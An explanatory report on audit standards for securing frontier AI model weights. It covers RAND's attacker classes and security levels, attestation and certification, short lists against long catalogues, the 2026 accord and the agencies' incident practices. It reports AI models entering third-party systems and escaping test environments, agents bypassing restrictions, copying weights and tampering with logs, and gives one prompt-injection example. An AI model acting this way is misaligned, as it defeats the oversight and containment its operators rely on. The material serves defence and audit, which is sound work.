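# Audit standards for securing frontier AI model weights and infrastructure

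## What is being protected, from whom, and what an audit is

A security audit standard for frontier AI is a written set of requirements that an independent examiner can use to judge how well a lab protects its models from theft. A lab here means a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A thief would most want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Labs now face demands to prove that they can prevent such theft, and specialists disagree about what should count as proof.

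One camp wants the audit standard to be a short list of four to twenty specific safeguards, few enough for a company's board to go through item by item. Another would adapt the control catalogues that governments already use, which run to hundreds of entries. A third trusts lists of any length less and would rather pay skilled people to attack the lab and see how far they get. This disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a thief would take, which thieves a lab has to plan for, and what an auditor certifies.

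### Model weights and their copies

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output is good. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes these numbers as representing the model's knowledge. The numbers are stored in files, and anyone with access to a file can copy it.

Much of the vocabulary for discussing the theft of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. The report concentrates on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the data, the engineering and the computing power. RAND put the computing power alone at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids these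 expenses and needs only the model's architecture and hardware to run it. The architecture is the structure that existed before training, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

A lab cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights or switch it off, and it may not notice the theft because it still has the original. It also cannot refuse dangerous requests to that copy or ban abusive users, because those protections depend on the model running on machines the lab controls. Developers who deliberately publish a model's weights give up the same control, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". A thief is in the same position as someone who downloads a published model. If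 the thief then posts the file online, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

So a standard for weights has to aim to prevent theft, or to detect it fast enough to interrupt the copying. File size helps a little, because frontier weights run to terabytes and an unauthorised transfer of that size is easier to spot than the theft of a password or a design document.

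A lab never has just one copy of its weights, which makes them harder to protect. RAND distinguishes five environments in which models need protection. The first is the training cluster, which produces the weights and saves checkpoints (snapshots of the model during training). In the second, researchers work with trained models, for instance to fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose). The third holds models deployed for the lab's own staff, and the fourth holds models that customers reach through inference servers, the machines that answer their requests. The fifth is on the premises of another organisation that runs the model independently. Some of these machines may belong to a cloud provider, in which case the lab's security also depends on the provider's buildings and employees.

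Attackers may also reach the weights through stray copies. A backup may have weaker protection than the main file, and a researcher may make a "temporary" copy and forget it. RAND cites cases from outside AI. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop containing records of 17.5 million people, and attackers obtained Uber's user data through backups in a less secure, non-production system. RAND estimates that at a company with ordinary defences, even an amateur has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of making progress through a stray copy, while the intelligence services of capable states have a chance above 80 per cent.

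A lab can at least make an inventory of its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the research ideas behind a model, which exist in code, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A lab can gather its weights onto a few secured servers, and centralising them is the first of seven priority measures RAND published with its 2024 study. An auditor checking whether the weights are safe would also have to start by finding out where they all are.

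### Attackers and security levels

To work out what a lab is up against, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around that system
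- attacking components specific to AI
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps
- entering buildings and tampering with devices
- compromising suppliers
- working on people, through bribery, extortion or planted job candidates

The attack vectors range from guessing a password to a military takeover of the site. Most have been used in documented attacks. The experts said the rest were either likely to emerge or known from cases that have never become public.

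RAND sorts attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The budget for a single OC5 operation is a million times that of an OC1 operation. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop operations in the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Level that should stop it | Examples of what the level adds |
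|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Interfaces that make copying the weights difficult, an insider-threat programme |
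| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Complete network isolation of stored weights |

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while a program processes it. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3.

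RAND links vectors to levels by estimating each class of attacker's odds of success. One vector is the discovery of an existing flaw in the "machine learning stack", the specialised software and hardware on which models train and run. In January 2024, for example, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that let a malicious program read private memory, possibly including model weights, from another program on the same machine. RAND gives an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, a lone professional 20 to 40 per cent, a crime syndicate 60 to 80 per cent, and the best-resourced state more than 80 per cent.

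The table's ranking of attackers is probably more reliable than any one percentage in it. The percentages are rounded summaries of expert opinion, not counts of real attacks. The experts agreed much more closely about weak attackers than about states, and most of them regarded the odds for AI-specific attacks as highly uncertain. The percentages apply to a victim with only SL1-type defences, and "success" means a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, which may be several steps short of having them. They also describe a single operation, so a lab that attracts many attackers faces worse odds than those in the table.

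RAND assigned each safeguard that counters a particular vector to the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20 per cent chance of making that vector work. For example, RAND estimates that planting a job candidate is beyond OC1 to OC3 but realistic for OC4, so by this rule the countermeasures start at SL4. The team then adjusted the results with its experts, partly to build in redundancy. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers or most of them, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for everyone.

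One of the 38 attack vectors, model distillation, needs no access to the weights. The attacker puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains a second model on the answers. In 2024, RAND's experts thought this fairly hard, giving a crime syndicate a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success and a top state 40 to 60 per cent, but they noted that this could change fast. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A firm that does this gets an imitation of the model without obtaining the original weights. An auditor who checks only server security will learn nothing about this route, so a standard has to state whether "theft" includes it.

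The press already treats the levels as grades, which RAND did not quite intend. RAND describes the lists of safeguards as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warns that judging whether a real system meets them is difficult and even controversial. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on what it calls a "widely accepted set of standards". The claim comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If the claim is right, the two labs may be able to stop criminal gangs but should not expect to stop a state agency's routine operations.

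Even then, the result depends a good deal on who did the grading and how, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same lab. SL3 means that a system would probably hold against a given attacker, and its list of controls is an expert estimate of what that requires. Other groups have since written fuller control sets for SL3 and SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to make room for a parallel scale for research ideas, but the older names are still more common.

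### How an audit works

Security audits of this kind take their logic from accounting. In the United States, the relevant form is an attestation, in which an independent certified public accountant (CPA) examines another party's claim and gives an opinion on it. A lab might claim, for example, that no one can export model weights from its servers unless two people approve.

The first requirement is written criteria. For the two-person rule, these would have to define what counts as an export and who may approve one. Under the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, criteria are suitable by definition if they come from a committee that the AICPA's council has designated. If a lab, think tank or investor draws up the criteria, somebody has to show that they can support a judgement.

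Management then measures itself against the criteria and makes a written claim, called the "assertion". The lab would state that the two-person rule was in force, and when. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older American standard, allows the assertion to take several forms, such as a narrative description or a passage in a letter, if it identifies what management is presenting and the date or period covered. Without a written assertion, the accountant can still report but should restrict who may use the report. MNCPA, the Minnesota accountants' society, describes a newer variant in which management makes no assertion and the CPA does the measuring. In both versions, the CPA must be independent of the organisation being examined.

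The auditor then gathers evidence. For the lab's rule, this might mean reading the policy, inspecting the settings that enforce it, questioning the administrators, and checking whether each export in a sample from the logs had two approvals. A more suspicious auditor might attempt an export with only one approval.

The last step is the opinion. According to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the current standard, the accountant seeks "reasonable assurance" that the claim is free of material misstatement, then states in writing whether the subject meets the criteria "in all material respects". Reasonable assurance is less than certainty. More important here, the opinion depends on the criteria. If they cover exports from the main servers but not backups, a lab can earn a clean opinion while a full copy of its best model sits on a neglected backup disk.

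Audits also differ in the period they cover. An auditor can check a control's design, meaning whether it would do its job if it worked as described, or go further and check its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it did work throughout a period. For example, the two-person rule might look sound when the auditor visits in March, but in May an engineer might bypass it for an export needed to fix an urgent fault. A design check in March cannot catch that. A check of operating effectiveness over the whole year might, if its sample includes that export. One lapse in a year is a minor finding for most company data, but it may be enough for a thief to steal model weights.

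### Self-assessment, certification and attestation

The cheapest way to use any of these sets of criteria is self-assessment, in which a lab compares itself with them and announces the result. This amounts to an attestation that stops after management's assertion, because no outsider tests the claim.

Certification adds an outside body that checks the organisation against a standard and issues a certificate. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its security. IEC (2022), one of its two publishers, says the requirements are generic and apply to organisations of any type or size, and that a company claiming conformity cannot leave out any of the core clauses. Senior managers must review the system at planned intervals, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*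 explains, and the bodies that issue certificates can themselves be accredited. The certificate is a fairly modest assurance that the organisation "has put in place a system to manage risks", in the words of ISO (2022), the other publisher. A lab could have such a system and still decide, after careful review, to accept the risk of a state stealing its weights.

SOC 2 is the American attestation for companies that handle other people's data. It produces a report by a licensed CPA, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* notes, though marketing often blurs the difference. The auditor uses the AICPA's criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011) distinguishes a Type 1 report, which covers a point in time, from a Type 2 report, which covers a period. Type 1 covers only the design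 of controls, while Type 2 also covers their operating effectiveness (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). Companies may show the report to customers, regulators, suppliers and directors, but wider use is restricted, so members of the public could not read a lab's report.

Readers of either document need to check its scope. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria*, a SOC 2 report can cover a whole company, one division, one function or a single type of information. A lab could therefore hold a spotless Type 2 report on the service that stores its customers' conversations even if the auditor never examined the training cluster.

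Neither scheme is short. The AICPA has 61 criteria, each a broad statement that a company meets with controls it chooses. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* reports that the AICPA's cross-reference between these criteria and NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main control catalogue, has 385 pairings. Open Security Architecture, using AI models as raters, kept only 135 of them, so even professionals disagree about how much detail a single criterion implies.

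Advocates of a short list propose four to twenty items. Their target is narrower than the AICPA's because they care about one kind of asset and one kind of loss, and a single well-chosen control can block many routes. But there are 38 known routes to the weights, and according to RAND, weakness on just one of them is in most cases enough to compromise a lab's security. How short can the criteria be and still support an auditor's opinion that a lab's weights are safe from theft?

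## The case for short lists that a board can enforce

People who favour short lists argue that an audit should be usable by the people who must act on it. Closing a gap in a lab's defences costs money and slows researchers down, and when the security and research teams disagree about whether that is worth it, senior management or the board has to decide. Few directors are security engineers. If they receive findings on several hundred controls, they will probably read a summary instead, written by the management they are meant to be checking. With eight items, they can ask about each one, understand the answer and ask again next quarter.

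A short list also sets priorities. A security team without time for hundreds of controls has to choose which to do first, and it may start with the easiest. The people who write a short list make that choice in public, where others can dispute it. A lab can also start on eight items the week it receives them, while it might spend months deciding which parts of a catalogue apply to it.

The last advantage of a short list is that a gap is hard to hide. A lab's result of 290 out of 300 controls can look excellent even if one of the missing ten is the control that stops an engineer from copying the weights to a laptop. On a list of eight, a director would notice that this control was unmet.

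That last point also counts against short lists, since nobody will notice that a safeguard is missing if it was never on the list. Advocates can reply that a lab that can't get eight safeguards right is unlikely to manage three hundred, but this holds only if the eight are the right ones for what the lab is protecting.

### Lists for ordinary organisations

Security agencies made this argument to ordinary companies and government departments long before model weights became a concern. People most often cite three of their lists as examples to follow.

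| List | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Essential Eight (Australia) | Patch applications; patch operating systems; use multifactor authentication; restrict administrator privileges; allow only approved programs to run; restrict Microsoft Office macros; switch off risky features in browsers and similar software; make regular backups |
| Cyber Essentials (United Kingdom) | Firewalls; secure configuration; security updates; control of user access; protection against malware |
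| CIS Controls, first implementation group (United States) | 56 safeguards under 15 headings: device inventory, software inventory, data protection, secure configuration, account management, access control, vulnerability management, logging, email and browser protection, malware defences, data recovery, network equipment, staff training, service providers, incident response |

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, introduced the Essential Eight in 2017. It chose the eight from its 37 recommended strategies as a baseline, reasoning that no set of measures stops every attack but these make a break-in much harder. It also argued that adopting them in advance can cost less than cleaning up after a serious incident. The agency grades organisations from Maturity Level Zero to Maturity Level Three, with higher levels meant to counter more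 capable attackers, and advises reaching the same level on all eight before moving up. An organisation therefore cannot use strong backups to make up for careless handling of administrator accounts, and a board that knows the overall level knows the worst result on the list.

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to deal with common, low-skill attacks from the internet. For the basic certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire on five topics, and a board member or someone of equivalent rank signs a declaration that the answers are true. This is about as close as any existing scheme comes to a list that a board enforces, because a director has to sign for the answers and can understand the topics. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same topics, but an assessor also runs technical tests. British insurance figures suggest that certified firms make fewer claims, though they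 may have been more careful to begin with.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, divides the 153 safeguards in its CIS Controls into three cumulative groups. It calls the first group "essential cyber hygiene" and recommends it as a minimum for every organisation, including small ones with little security expertise. This group contains 56 safeguards under 15 headings. No board will go through the safeguards one at a time, but it could manage the headings. Penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, appears only in the later groups.

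All three lists require prompt updates, multifactor authentication and tight limits on administrator accounts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach in their Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* describes as minimum practices against the most common and damaging threats.

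Basic security measures are still useful now that attackers use AI, according to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) ranks safeguards by how well they work against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient attackers, often backed by states. The agency checked its recommendations against AI-generated attack plans and found that the recommendations held up. Organisations begin with "Tier 0", meant to produce quick wins, and work through three further tiers. The early steps include an inventory of the network, multifactor authentication and patching. The guide is the best current support for the claim that a lab should do a few basic things first. But NSA warns that the safeguards do not cover every attack and that nobody should rely on them alone.

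The British and CIS lists are meant to stop less capable attackers, roughly RAND's amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2). The Australian agency accepts that even its top level will generally not stop an attacker who is willing to put enough time, money and effort into one target. A lab that fails these lists has serious security weaknesses, but passing them gives little assurance against a crime syndicate and less against a state. The lists also contain nothing specific to model weights, and some items, such as those on Office macros, suit an ordinary office better than a training cluster. Labs therefore need at least a few items of their own.

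### RAND's seven measures

RAND proposed some in 2024. Its seven priority measures are all about keeping the weights from leaving. A director could turn each of them into a question without knowing much about computers:

| Measure | A question for management |
|---|---|
| Centralise all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems with restricted access | How many copies are there, and where? |
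| Reduce the number of people with authorisation | How many people can get at the weights now, and how many could a year ago? |
| Harden the interfaces to the weights against copying | Could a researcher with normal access take the file out of the building? |
| Have outside experts attack the system | When did they last try, and how far did they get? |
| Build several layers of defence | Which single failure would expose the weights? |
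| Run an insider-threat programme | Who is watching the administrators? |
| Adopt confidential computing | Can whoever operates the machine read the weights while the model runs? |

The measures also reinforce each other. A lab that keeps fewer copies has fewer interfaces to harden, and its insider-threat team has fewer people to watch if fewer are authorised. Researchers rarely need the file itself, so a hardened interface can let them send the model inputs and read its outputs while blocking bulk copying, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use, which ordinary encryption doesn't do because a server normally has to decrypt them first.

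In 2024, RAND judged that labs had not widely implemented any of the seven measures but could achieve all of them within a year. This is probably the best argument for the short list as a tool for labs, because it gives a board specific tasks, a reason to believe they are achievable and a deadline to enforce. A short list can also be demanding. This one includes confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, and neither Cyber Essentials nor the Essential Eight contains anything like it.

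RAND's list leaves out most of what the general lists contain. It has no item for patching or multifactor authentication, and weights that were perfectly centralised but kept on unpatched servers would still be easy to steal. RAND could leave the basics out because its lowest security levels already include many of them. A board that adopted only RAND's seven items would also need a general list. The total would then be between twelve and twenty-two items, depending on whether the board picked the British list, the Australian one or the CIS headings, and a committee could review that many in an afternoon.

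### What the labs' own forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading labs, drew its list from what those members had published and from talks with their security experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* has six headings:

- apply fundamental security principles
- manage security proactively
- secure the deployment and distribution of models
- run insider-threat detection
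- prepare for incidents and recovery
- use existing standards

The Forum recommends encrypting weights in storage, including backups, and when they move between machines. It also recommends "quorum-based" access, which requires two or more administrators to cooperate on a critical operation, much like a two-person rule for exporting weights. A less common item on its list is the compromise assessment, an independent search for signs that an attacker is already inside. This would be useful to a board because a lab may not notice that its weights have been copied.

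The list overlaps with RAND's on layered defence, limited access, outside testing and insiders. It has no item for reducing the number of copies, hardening interfaces against copying or confidential computing, which are the measures most specific to weights. Some of the items it does have work against each other. The Forum wants backups from which a firm can quickly restore its models, which is sensible protection against loss, but each backup is another copy that a thief could find. Encrypting the backups helps as long as the thief does not also get the key.

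The 29 recommendations are harder for a board to manage than their six headings suggest, and many have qualifications such as "when appropriate". The labs' own Frontier Model Forum describes them as a starting point that may not suit every firm. For its minimum baseline, it points to existing general standards such as the CIS Controls. The document is useful evidence of what labs considered good practice, but a director would find it harder to use to show that a lab had fallen short, because the lab can answer most of the recommendations with "we considered it".

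### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long plus a page of signatures. As *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out, "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI. It does not imply a machine more intelligent than every human. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the order covers correspondence, communications and other non-statutory documents, and older documents can stay as they are.

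The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
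- an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find

The last promise matters most to anyone who wants boards to enforce security. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a way to keep safety from remaining a technical matter buried inside an engineering organisation. The Western Journal quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the day after the signing that it was a significant step for the leaders of every major American lab to commit to controls and several layers of audits. He said this should give people more confidence in the technology.

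The Accord is also an example of how fast a short document can move. On 3 December 2026, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force, and a White House statement reported by CNA (2026) set these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
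| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

That is about four months from signature to board review, and negotiators would struggle to agree on a long list in that time. The short schedule also means a company could hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards exist, and an auditor can't give an opinion without criteria. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies still have to settle what the auditors will test.

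For a board worried about theft, the bigger problem is that a lab could keep all four promises while a foreign intelligence service copied its best model. None of the four layers mentions model weights, thieves or spies. "Cybersecurity" appears in a list of areas in which a company should monitor its models, next to biosecurity and chemical threats, and the concern is what a model could do to other people's computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording with a run of incidents at three of the signatories, and the Accord is a response to them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into third-party systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

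The Accord is also short in a different way from RAND's list. It specifies who should check the controls but lets each company choose them. A director on the new committee could use it to ask whether the internal team exists and whether the auditor has reported, but would need another source for questions about copies, interfaces and administrators.

The signatories also do not include everyone who holds weights. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Neither company has promised anything under the Accord, though both run large cloud services that host other labs' models.

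### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published their own list, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that can use tools and act without a person approving each step. The practices follow the course of an incident. The examples for the later stages come from The National Law Review's summary.

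| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Give each agent only the access its task needs |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Make sure agents cannot tamper with the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the agent and pause similar ones |
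| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell third parties whose systems the agent broke into |

These practices are much more specific than the Accord. The one on technical controls has ten numbered parts, including a strict list of the network addresses an agent may contact, with the traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. A board could draw good questions from the practices, and may eventually have legal reasons to ask them. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, even though the agencies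 say the practices are not legal or compliance guidance.

But the ten practices, too, are mainly about models that exceed their bounds. They address what NIST, NSA and CISA call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. The agencies distinguish this, where an AI system is the source of the incident, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its data is the target. Examples include an agent that bypasses network restrictions or moves sensitive data to a system where it should not be (NSA, 2026).

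The definition leaves out much of what a thief might do. For example, a spy could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a web page so that a lab's agent reads it and uploads a file of weights. The agencies count the agent's action as instructed, because the instruction came from an adversary, so they do not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also leaves out a spy bribing an administrator to copy the file, because no agent is involved.

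The text does mention weights in one part of the practice on technical controls, which tells organisations to restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, particularly "channels for creating copies of SI model weights". The concern is that a model could copy itself to a place where nobody is monitoring it. The same restrictions would hinder an outsider who had taken control of an agent, so an auditor assessing protection against theft could fairly give a lab credit for them. They would be less effective against an outsider with an employee's password, since the limits on network access apply to agents and a lab may give its staff more freedom.

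The practices could even increase the risk of theft in one respect. Under them, a lab should preserve whatever weights and intermediate checkpoints investigators need after an incident. This helps investigators work out why a model misbehaved, but it creates an archive of the files that RAND recommends keeping in as few places as possible. A lab following both lists would have to store that archive on the same restricted systems as the originals, and a director would have to know to ask whether it had done so.

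### Putting the lists together

Of the four lists aimed at labs, RAND's and the Forum's are about protecting the weights, while the two from autumn 2026 are about containing the model. The newer two have the political backing. Containment is worth overseeing, but boards that adopt these lists should not take a good report on it as evidence that nobody can steal the weights.

A stronger proposal would combine the Accord's board committee, outside auditor and dates with RAND's seven measures, which would give the committee something to enforce. One of the general lists would cover patching and passwords. The result would focus on theft and still be short enough for directors to go through item by item.

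The Accord leaves room for this, since the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Hindustan Times reports that Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. But writing a common list may be awkward for them. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. A list from NIST or another public body would avoid some of that antitrust risk, and the agencies can produce one quickly, since they published the ten practices 17 days after the Accord.

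## The case for long control catalogues adapted to AI

People who prefer long catalogues argue that an attacker needs only one gap, so a standard has to cover every route they could realistically take, even if no director will ever read all of it.

Suppose a disk holding a checkpoint fails, and a technician returns it to the manufacturer under warranty without wiping it. A lab could carry out all seven of RAND's priority measures and still make this mistake, because none of them is about discarded hardware. The government catalogue NIST SP 800-53 has entries on wiping storage media before they leave the organisation, on visiting maintenance staff, and on employees who resign. Few directors would think to ask about all of these, but with a catalogue they don't have to, because NIST has been collecting such entries since 2005.

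Advocates of short lists object that a high score on a long list can hide a serious gap. This problem comes from reporting a total. If a standard maps each control to the attack vectors it blocks, an auditor can report which vectors remain open. Directors would then read about thirty lines on routes to the weights and see even a single missing control next to the theft it makes possible.

The other big advantage is that auditors already know how to test these controls. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* notes that US federal agencies generally follow a NIST procedure that calls for controls from SP 800-53. Many assessors have therefore worked with these controls before. NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess them. *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a guide from the compliance vendor The Art of Service, lists the evidence an assessor examines under that volume for each control. Anyone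 who writes eight new safeguards also has to write a test for each, and until assessors agree on those tests, they may reach different verdicts on the same lab.

### How to make an overlay

Nobody proposes to apply the whole catalogue to a lab. The Art of Service counts 1,014 entries in the August 2025 release, grouped into 20 families such as access control and personnel security. The entries include controls and "enhancements", optional additions that strengthen a control. Many entries, such as those on getting people's consent to use their data, have little to do with model theft.

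An overlay is a published set of catalogue controls adapted to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from its project on overlays for AI, whoever writes an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank.

Adapting a control catalogue begins with choosing a baseline, the set of controls that an organisation should have before anyone adds to it. NIST has three security baselines, low, moderate and high, for systems whose compromise would do increasing amounts of harm. For its own AI overlays, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline, though it has invited reviewers to suggest alternatives. A lab that stopped at the moderate baseline would lack SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), which is the catalogue entry closest to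 the lab's main worry about its weights.

The next step is to map threats to controls. NIST matches controls to the attacks in its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, has done something similar for ordinary cloud systems. Its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology* explains that analysts scored each control in FedRAMP's high baseline on how well it protects against, detects or helps respond to each technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A security team can use such scores to decide which controls in a long catalogue to implement first.

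Matching controls to threats takes judgement, and the results are only as good as that judgement. RAND's *Security Controls Related to Model Weights* pairs 19 controls with threats from published lists of AI risks. Most of the pairings make sense, such as keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices to prevent theft. But the table also lists regular backups as helping to prevent theft, although they add to the copies that a thief could find. Five of the 19 controls call for encrypting the weights in some form, so the number of controls overstates how many different obstacles a thief would meet. NIST (2020) similarly warns that when tables match its controls to those of other frameworks, the matches are not always one-to-one and the analysis behind them can be subjective.

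After mapping their threats, standard-setters keep the controls that address them and adapt the wording. The best published example for frontier labs is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which prints NIST's text followed by the additions for AI. One catalogue entry requires organisations to check incoming data for "unsanctioned information", which traditionally covers things like malicious code. The draft extends the term to poisoned training data and to jailbreak attempts, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, so auditors can apply an existing procedure to a new kind of attack.

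Thiergart and colleagues themselves describe reliable detection of such content as an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that a lab screens its data, but not that the screening would catch a state agency's attack. A long catalogue can therefore include controls for a route of attack that do not reliably block it.

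Many catalogue entries also contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. For example, one control requires certain devices to prove their identity before they connect, and each organisation specifies which devices. The SL5 draft fills the blank with the accelerators (the chips that train and run models) in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network that holds a protected model's weights.

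Finally, the SL5 draft adds material that the catalogue lacks. It has a separate chapter on secure buildings because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent of the draft's construction rules. It also takes a control on keeping an inventory of suppliers from another NIST publication.

### From a two-person rule to a rule about weights

AC-3(2), an enhancement in the access control family, shows what these steps do to a single entry. It is the catalogue's version of two-person approval. Thiergart and colleagues carry it most of the way to a requirement about weights:

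| Stage | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| NIST's requirement | "Enforce dual authorization" for privileged commands or other actions that the organisation defines |
| NIST's explanation | Two authorised people must approve; consider rotating the duty, so that the pair are less likely to collude |
| SL5 guidance on scope | Concentrate on operations that involve protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them |
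| SL5 guidance on people | For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian from the most strictly vetted group of staff |
| SL5 guidance on enforcement | Split a secret between the two people, or use a workflow that will not proceed without both approvals |
| Left to the lab | The exact list of commands and actions |

The last row matters most for an audit. The draft doesn't fill in the catalogue's blank, so a lab could list only "export" and forget that an administrator can also copy the weights by restoring a backup. A finished rule might require two approvals, one from a custodian, before anyone exports, decrypts, restores or moves a protected model's weights, and require the software to refuse the operation otherwise. An auditor could test that by asking for a complete log of these operations, checking the approvals in a sample, looking up whether the custodians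 had passed their vetting, and attempting an export with one approval.

The Frontier Model Forum's shorter list also has a two-person rule, but the draft overlay adds the controls that support it. Two approvals offer less protection if one approver is a spy and the other approves colleagues' requests without checking them, so the draft ties the rule to staff vetting. They also offer less protection if someone can copy the decryption keys, so other controls require hardware that protects the keys. A short list with a two-person rule relies on someone else to handle vetting and key protection.

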